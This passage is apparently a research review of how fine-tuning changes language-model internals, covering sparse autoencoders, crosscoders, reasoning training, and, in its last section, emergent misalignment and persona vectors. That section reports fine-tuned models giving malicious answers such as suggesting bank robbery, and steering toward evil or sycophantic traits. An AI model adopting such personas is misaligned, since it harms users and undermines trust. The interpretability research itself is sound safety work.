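An SAE trained on a base model can reconstruct a feature that the base model never had. Suppose the base model has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one latent for each, and chat training adds a new feature along (0.6, 0.8). The old SAE can reconstruct it exactly by setting the first latent to 0.6 and the second to 0.8. Unexplained variance stays at zero, and the new feature looks like a change in when the two old features fire. This is the pattern the feature-drift hypothesis predicts.

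Real dictionaries are large enough to allow many such combinations, so nearly any direction can be built from their latents. A cosine near 1 in the refusal experiment would therefore have been convincing only if a few latents were enough to reach it.

A feature assembled from parts uses two latents where a dictionary made for the chat model would need one, so a rise in the number of active latents could be a warning sign. In the 2024 test, the Mistral base SAE used 95 latents per token on the base model and 126 on the chat model, but the Qwen base SAE went from 22 to 18, so the sign isn't consistent. A TopK SAE can't show this rise because its number of active latents is fixed, and any shortage of latents appears as reconstruction error instead.

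Small new features can also go unnoticed. If the dictionary entirely missed a feature that accounted for 0.5% of the variance, the unexplained variance would rise by only about half a percentage point, much less than the 2–3% that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change of model. But a large error doesn't necessarily mean that a new feature has formed, because the dictionary may have missed an old one.

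Better evidence would have to come from the base model. In the example, a researcher could check whether the base model ever activates the two features together in that proportion as a unit, and whether steering it along (0.6, 0.8) produces the new behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid freezing the dictionary by continuing to train the base model's SAE, so that each latent can follow changes in the language model. This preserves the link between old and new latents, which training two SAEs separately would lose, but an SAE's latents can shift somewhat even if the language model stays the same.

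### Latents that only the chat model uses

Research with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, has led to nearly the opposite conclusion. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they describe as preliminary. According to Minder and colleagues, this line of work found latents with no direction in the base model, and researchers suggested that fine-tuning had introduced the concepts those latents represent.

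Latents exclusive to one model were often hard to understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues' *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* reports that they tended to be active on much of the text and to respond to several unrelated things. The penalty used to train the crosscoders may partly explain this, because it can make shared features look exclusive. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the chat-only latents most affected by this problem were also the least interpretable.

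Minder and colleagues used Latent Scaling to test the chat-only latents of two crosscoders. Most of the L1 crosscoder's latents failed, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. To pass, a latent needed a ratio below 0.2 on the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct and below 0.5 on the part it reconstructed. The BatchTopK crosscoder also had more passing latents when the researchers compared equal numbers of candidates. They saw similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family.

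The surviving latents mostly concern the conversation itself. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond when a user states something false, asks about the model's feelings or experiences, leaves out information the model needs, or specifies the length of the answer. An assistant has to make these distinctions, while a model that only predicts web text seldom needs to.

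Many of the chat-only latents also depend on the chat template. About 40% fire mainly on its markers, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. To test how much the markers matter, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's everywhere except at the markers, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This brought the output at least as close to the real chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents had.

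This is consistent with the concepts coming from pretraining. A base model isn't trained on a chat template, so nothing in its training would lead it to collect information at the template's markers. Chat training might teach the model to recognise a harmful request with pretrained features and then record the result at the marker, where later tokens can use it. A crosscoder compares the two models token by token, so it would find a latent at the marker that only the chat model uses, even if the base model had represented the same property earlier in the sentence.

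The crosscoder also misses part of what chat training changed. When Minder and colleagues used all its latents to convert base activations into chat activations, they closed 78% of the gap between the two models' outputs on the early tokens of an answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. The chat-only latents therefore describe the start of a chat model's answer better than the rest of it, and the unreconstructed part could contain new features.

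SAEs can be trained on activation differences to find what changed between two models. Jacob and Santiago trained one with about 18,000 latents on the differences between Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. Adding one latent made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. In 42% of 1,000 continuations of a greeting, a hybrid of the base model's first layers and the chat model's later ones wrote "or concerns" after the offer to help with any questions. Adding another, inhibitory latent cut this to 2%. Chat training thus also suppresses behaviors of the base model, which a search for added features could miss.

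A latent from this method is a direction in which the two models differ. If a base feature has the value 2 on some text and chat training raises it to 5, the difference is three times the old direction, and the SAE will learn that direction as readily as a new one. Comparing these latents with the base model's dictionary would help to distinguish new directions from existing features whose values changed, if the base dictionary is good enough.

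The base and chat models in all these comparisons have at most 9 billion parameters. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to larger models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. But it compares post-trained models from different developers, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so it can show how two assistants differ but not which of their features came from pretraining.

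### Small changes in activations, large changes in latents

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for a particular task. This change is narrower than the original chat training, and researchers can more easily see which latents it affects. Standard crosscoders may not suit such small changes well, because they don't enforce separation between shared and exclusive features during training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) develops a version for narrow fine-tuning. Two other 2026 studies keep a fixed SAE and track its latents.

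Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three tasks used 2,000 examples each, and the last used only 50. Chopra compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, as well as the latents of an SAE trained on the original chat model. The table gives the average cosine similarities at an early and a late layer of the model's 26.

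| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations barely changed direction, but the SAE latents changed considerably, especially in the late layer. This is probably partly because the activations share a large component, which keeps their cosine similarity high even when the rest changes. The SAE subtracts a constant vector from each activation before encoding it, and if that vector is close to the average activation, the latents depend mostly on what remains.

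The SAE's threshold can also exaggerate small changes. If a latent has a threshold of 1 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its value drops from 1.05 to 0. A latent cosine of 0.557 therefore doesn't prove an equally large change in meaning. Comparing it with the effect of a random change of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the task.

To find which features were affected, Chopra identified the main directions in which the activations had moved and recorded which latents switched on or off along them. A language model then sorted the latents by topic. In the late layer, code-related latents made up 40% of those affected by the sentence task and 25% of those affected by the mathematics task, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task.

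The percentages come from very few latents. The analysis kept only the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction, so 40% is four latents. Chopra's finding that refusal training mainly affects early layers comes from the same procedure. It is based on 30 affected latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, apparently because the analysis used three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The latent cosines in the table suggest the opposite, with much more change in layer 22 for refusal too. The counts also can't show how few latents change, because the procedure fixed the number for each direction.

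### Forecasting which latents will move

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, measured how concentrated the change from fine-tuning is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was also already a chat model, on 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change in one late layer. That is a high share for so few latents, but the other three quarters of the change was spread over the rest of the dictionary.

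Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly reduced accuracy on a mathematics test, while zeroing random latents did little harm. Most latents in an SAE are inactive on any given text, so zeroing random ones often changes nothing. Equally active latents that hadn't changed would have been a fairer comparison.

The researchers then asked whether they could identify these latents before any fine-tuning. They put a few worked solutions into the prompt and recorded which latents changed. Of the 100 latents that changed most, 57 were also among the top 100 after fine-tuning. The overlap was 62 for a code dataset and 57 for a health dataset.

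This is some of the better evidence for reuse in these experiments, because a prompt can only activate what the model already has. It isn't conclusive, since very active latents have more room to change and could top both lists for that reason alone. It also depends on each latent keeping its meaning during fine-tuning, so it can't be used to test persistence.

Zhang and colleagues used the predicted latents to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning on other subjects. If D is the set of 100 latents, the score for a subject is

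average over questions x of Σ_{j in D} [f_j(examples, x) − f_j(x)]²

where f_j(x) is the value of latent j on the question alone, and f_j(examples, x) is its value when solved questions from the same subject come first. A high score means that the subject uses the latents that fine-tuning is likely to change.

After Qwen was trained on mathematics, its performance fell by 9.8% on engineering questions but by only 0.2% on law questions. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and the size of such changes was above 0.7. When the researchers added 220 training examples from engineering and law, divided in proportion to the scores, performance on the two subjects became more balanced.

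The score predicts how much performance changes but not whether it rises or falls. Performance dropped in nearly every subject, so the score mostly ranked subjects by the size of the drop. The correlation also comes from subjects the researchers selected for having the largest or smallest changes, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all subjects.

The forecasts were poor for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Worked solutions in the prompt affected different latents from those that training changed, perhaps because in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts rather than from reference answers. When Zhang and colleagues took the changed latents from the trained model instead, the correlation was strong again. The old dictionary could therefore still describe which subjects the training affected, but only after the training was done.

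## Does reasoning training create new features or use old ones?

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer, and they often stop partway to check a result or try another approach. Developers train them in two ways. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts. In distillation, it learns to imitate a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so it can pick up patterns it would almost never have produced itself. Studies often group together models trained in these two ways. Several well-known results come from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned only by imitation, so those results aren't direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

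### Can the base model already solve the problems?

If reasoning training adds new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem and a pass@256 of 92%.

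Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already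 reach. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, stayed well above its base model as the number of attempts increased.

A high pass@k can overstate what a base model can do, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

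Liu and colleagues' *ProRL* (2025) reports instead that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve, according to Du, Tang and colleagues' *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). Du and colleagues' own test favours Yue and colleagues' view. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved each at least once in 64 samples. But the base model succeeded in 23.5% of single samples, so these problems weren't at the edge of its ability.

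Results from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning can both expand and narrow the set of problems a model solves. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a growing number of other problems. Luck could explain some of the gains. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it in all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of solving it in 256 new attempts without any training. The same paper reports that training only on questions where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks,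 which this kind of luck doesn't explain.

Earlier training also affects how far coverage expands. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the models were first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1. In controlled tasks, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills only if the model already had the component skills. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that using part of a fixed compute budget for an intermediate training stage beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar tasks.

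Losses on some questions can hide gains on others in the overall score. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that learning to solve hard problems can expand coverage but comes with forgetting on easy ones. It also finds that the learned representation stays largely unchanged.

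These pass@k results cannot show whether the model has new features. A model could combine old features into a solution that its base model never writes, which would look like a new ability when measured by pass@k. It could also form a new feature that makes a familiar solution more frequent, which might leave pass@k at large k unchanged.

### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du and colleagues looked for changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is already a chat model, during 600 steps of GRPO training on mathematics. They pooled activations from 13 checkpoints, trained one TopK SAE on them and applied it unchanged to every checkpoint. Each latent therefore keeps the same direction throughout, so researchers can track its activity across checkpoints. Because the SAE was also trained on later checkpoints, it could learn features that GRPO training created, which an SAE trained only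 on the starting model could not.

The change was small and gradual. At layer 27 of 28, the overlap of active latents with the starting model fell to 0.716, which Du and colleagues describe as about 28% turnover. At this overlap, if a text activates 32 latents at each checkpoint, about 27 of them are the same. The largest change in any latent's average activity was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, and 0.060 in layer 27.

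The latents that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical markup, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that became less active respond to the objects and units in a problem, or to connecting text. About 86% of the total increase in activity came in the first 50 training steps.

These latents mattered because an answer earned reward only if it was correct and appeared in a required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Du and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with the wrapper requirement (strict), accuracy without it (lenient), and the share of answers with a valid wrapper. They then steered the starting model by adding the directions of the amplified latents at layer 27.

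| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with a valid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before reinforcement learning, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, though the paper's abstract reports about 80% recovery. The small rise in lenient accuracy was within the margin of error. Most of the improvement therefore came from putting answers in the required wrapper, and existing formatting features were enough to produce it. This supports reuse for formatting but provides little evidence about reasoning, which hardly improved in this run.

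Reasoning did improve in a longer run. The apparent plateau had come from a falling learning rate, so Du and colleagues resumed training from that point for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the starting model, and 98% of answers had a valid wrapper. Du and colleagues don't show that steering can reproduce this gain.

Du and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which can only draw on what a model already has. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's accuracy from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached through reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, the examples raised accuracy from 0.360 to 0.452, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.614. Prompting matched nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning on GSM8K but only about a third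 of it on MATH-500. The rest could come from new features, or from old ones that the examples don't activate.

A separate set of latents seems to carry out arithmetic. Deleting their contribution from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while deleting formatting latents changed it by less than 0.01. Adding the arithmetic latents' directions to the starting model didn't reproduce the effect of training. Holding the latents at a chosen level worked better but raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. These latents stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the starting model. A fixed vector can't replace the computation that keeps them active at the right strength.

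The SAE is a weak point in this evidence. It left 52% to 54% of the variance unexplained, and that part could contain a new feature. It was also trained only on the last token of each prompt, but Du and colleagues used it to interpret and steer the text that followed. A fixed dictionary can't show whether a feature's direction changed during training, as Nabi found in another small Qwen model. The same types of formatting latents grew in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests of whether individual features affected those models' behaviour were inconclusive.

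Du and colleagues also describe a synthetic benchmark, with features known in advance, for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new ones. It would test this more directly than any of their other experiments, but they report no results from it.

### An old direction that triggers backtracking

Distillation allows a stricter test of reuse because it gives models a noticeable new behavior. Reasoning models often backtrack, abandoning a line of reasoning with a word such as "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B uses representations already present in its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

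The distilled model wrote 300 solutions, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran the base and distilled models on these texts and recorded their activations at layer 10. For each model, they averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking event and subtracted the average over the full solutions. The two resulting directions, one per model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

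Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as much as adding the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Directions for other reasoning steps had much weaker effects on the distilled model, although random noise also increased backtracking somewhat. The base model's direction did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" at the output, so later layers must turn it into backtracking.

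Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. They don't know what the direction represents, but suppose it is doubt about the current step. The base model might represent this doubt without reconsidering the step. After distillation, the later layers would respond to the same signal by causing the model to write "Wait" and try another approach. Fine-tuning would then have kept the existing feature but created or greatly changed the circuit that responds to it.

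This direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active throughout much of the text, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks when it is absent or continues when it is present. The base model was reading the distilled model's text, so the experiment doesn't show that the same signal would appear when the base model writes its own. Ward and colleagues present the result as an existence proof from one model. Because that model is distilled, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning works the same way.

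### Giving the base model better timing

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base and reasoning models across nine pairs, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They propose that a base model can already carry out steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that reasoning training mainly teaches it when to take them. To test this, they built a hybrid in which a reasoning model determines when each step happens and the base model writes the solution.

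They first trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 latents on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's solutions. Each latent stands for one kind of step. For each kind, they trained a steering vector to make the base model more likely to predict the reasoning model's next token. While the hybrid writes, both models predict the next token. If the models agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE identifies which kind of step is most active in the reasoning model, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

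The hybrid recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning models for the four pairs trained with reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for distillation, although the scores for the four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. The cleanest comparison uses three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B, whose MATH-500 scores are shown below.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
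|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

The hybrids for the reinforcement learning pairs steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, but the content and timing of the steering mattered. In two of these pairs, choosing the kind of step at random lowered recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model.

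For the pair that Ward and colleagues studied, the hybrid recovered essentially nothing. This fits their finding that the base model has a direction related to backtracking but doesn't respond to it by backtracking. If distillation created the circuit that responds, the base model lacks that circuit, and steering can't activate it. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead have failed to find suitable vectors for the distilled models.

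The 76% figure probably overstates how much reasoning ability the base models already had. The hybrid runs the full reasoning model at every token to find disagreements, which provides more guidance than a simple rule about timing would. Some of the gap may also come from how base models respond to a bare prompt. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter version's 71.5%, although a much larger model should be better at school mathematics. The hybrid recovered 93.6% of the 32-billion-parameter model's gap on GSM8K but only about 50% to 60% on the two harder benchmarks.

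### Changes in how a solution unfolds

If reasoning training changes timing, the change should be visible in the order of a model's activations as well as in which features are active. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, recorded the activation at the end of each sentence in a model's solution and compressed it to a short vector z. They then fitted a switching dynamical system, which assumes that the model is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state s has its own rule for how one sentence leads to the next:

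z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

A table of transition probabilities gives how likely the model is to stay in a state or move to another. Harrasse and colleagues measured how far these probabilities are from random switching by calculating their total variation distance from a table in which every move is equally likely. The results below are averages over four benchmarks.

| Model pair | States in use, base → reasoning | Chance of staying, base → reasoning | Distance from random switching, base → reasoning |
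|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The last column adds little information to the other two, although Harrasse and colleagues emphasise it as the most consistent sign that reasoning models move between states in a more structured way. If there are K states and staying put is the only move more likely than 1/K, the distance in that column equals the chance of staying minus 1/K. This formula gives values within 0.02 of all eight reported distances when applied to the averages in the table. The increase for Qwen 14B therefore reflects a larger number of states rather than a clearer pattern of movement between them.

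Shuffling the sentences largely destroyed the pattern, so the states capture something about the order of the solution. The difference between base and reasoning models also remained when the researchers kept only problems that both had solved. But each model wrote its own solutions, and a text with more distinct stages would produce more states even if the network processed text in the same way. Running both models on the same solutions would show whether the difference comes from the text or from how the network processes it.

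An intervention gives better evidence of reuse. Harrasse and colleagues periodically nudged a base model's activations towards the transitions they had found in its reasoning version. Without any change to its weights, the base model then did better on difficult problems it had consistently failed. The original network must therefore be able to produce some of the reasoning model's dynamics.

They suggest that reinforcement learning stabilises states already present in the base model, because rewarding whole solutions favours sticking with a strategy. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since three of the reasoning models are distilled and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training.

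### Is new timing something new?

Suppose a base model has one direction for "the last step looks wrong" and another for "reconsider", but the first has no effect on the second. Training then adds a connection between them in an MLP without moving either direction. An SAE would find no new feature, only a "reconsider" latent that is active in more places. Persistence and reuse both hold, and the pretrained features are sufficient. But the new timing comes from a new circuit made from old features. The model now performs a computation that it didn't perform before, so it lacks what Nabi calls mechanistic stability.

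Timing could also depend on a new feature, because the base model may have no direction that represents the right moment to reconsider. Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid doesn't address this, because it takes its timing from the reasoning model. Researchers could test it by fitting a probe to the base model's activations on the reasoning model's solutions and checking whether the probe predicts, on new problems, which kind of step should come next. If it did, the base model would already have the information needed for timing, and training would only have to connect it to the right response. Ward and colleagues' direction is only a partial candidate for representing this information, since it can trigger backtracking but doesn't reliably predict it.

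## Can narrow training bring out broad traits the base model already represents?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its answers on almost any subject. One explanation is that the training brings out a character the model learned to write during pretraining. If so, the reuse claim would apply to personality traits as well as to skills such as backtracking.

### Emergent misalignment

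Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that these answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. In a control, the training data presented nearly identical vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The difference therefore probably comes from what each dataset implies about the assistant's intentions.

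In these tests, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Using a different judge or threshold can substantially change the rate for the same answers, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. The security-course control also doesn't always produce fewer misaligned answers than insecure code. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two datasets, insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the security-course version 4.5% to 8.0%.

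In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) caused broad misalignment by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields didn't cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

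### Villains and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation by training an SAE on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's pretraining text. They applied it to the chat model before and after the narrow fine-tuning and ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activity had risen on 44 test prompts. They then steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

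The strongest latent, called the toxic persona latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreak prompts. Several others activate on sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic lines in fan fiction. Adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

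The change in this latent's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

No single latent accounts for all the behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm latent caused factual errors. Each training dataset produced a different mixture of misbehaviours, and none matched the effect of any one latent.

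Training on good examples quickly reversed the misalignment. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, GPT-4o's misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning switches between existing characters, but any shallow change might be as easy to undo. The content of the good examples may not explain all such reversals, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained the almost immediate recovery in its experiments.

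Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE analysis on four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single latent made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the latents they picked by description caused misalignment, while random latents from the same pool almost never did. The rise in a latent's activity during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it steered the model, so a large rise is weak evidence that a latent causes the behaviour.

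They then searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful latents and found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and mocking opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause coherent misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to matching questions. After training on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the documents, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on pairs based on random documents.

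Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may attach a character formed in pretraining to the assistant's role, which would explain why text written like an assistant's answers works best. They don't know whether the documents they found helped form the latents, since the models' actual pretraining data isn't public. They also couldn't have identified a new feature, because they used a fixed dictionary.

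### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find a direction for a trait without an SAE. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A chat model answers the same questions twice, once with a prompt that encourages the trait and once with a prompt that suppresses it, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit. Like the refusal direction, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers at one layer. Researchers can use it to steer the model or to monitor whether fine-tuning is strengthening the trait.

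Preventive steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, as *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) explains. Suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 2 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. If the researcher adds the 2, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the value returns to 0 when the steering stops. If the researcher subtracts 1 during training, the weights have to raise the value by 3, and the value is 3 when the steering stops.

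Nadaf reports that in Drake and Eberstadt's 2026 experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, steering away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once.

Vectors taken from a chat model can't show whether pretraining created the traits, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They described a character called Alex and asked the model to continue a text about what Alex would do, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to behave in a certain way. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model towards evil, sycophancy and rudeness, although later vectors generally worked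 better.

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Steering the chat model can therefore work even with a direction far from its final position, so successful steering isn't evidence that the direction stayed fixed. The result was less uniform in Apertus-8B, where vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat model.

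### Do different datasets lead to the same direction?

If narrow training brings out an existing character, different kinds of bad advice should change the activations in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same activation direction. They extracted a direction from a misaligned model and added it to an aligned one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) follows this procedure with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If this steering makes an aligned model misaligned, its later layers already respond to the direction, even if the model rarely uses that direction without steering.

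Nadaf compared three versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, which Turner and colleagues had trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The changes in the three models' activations scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for matched random updates. Training on risky financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more probable relative to aligned ones, and training on bad medical advice did the same for financial questions. But all three datasets consist of bad advice, so some of the similarity may come from their shared form. In Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o experiments, the latents that insecure code activated differed most from those that the other datasets activated.

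A model could instead have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general solution is easier to reach. The narrow training data contains no penalty for the general solution, because every example is about medicine and a model that gives bad advice on everything fits the data just as well. The narrow solution also requires the model to check the topic. This difference is easy to see in a LoRA update of rank 1, which changes a matrix's output for the input x by

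b (a·x)

where a and b are vectors. The update always pushes along b, so only a·x can vary. For general misalignment, a·x can be roughly constant. For the narrow version, it has to be large on medical questions and close to zero on all others. Turner and colleagues found that a single update of this kind was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

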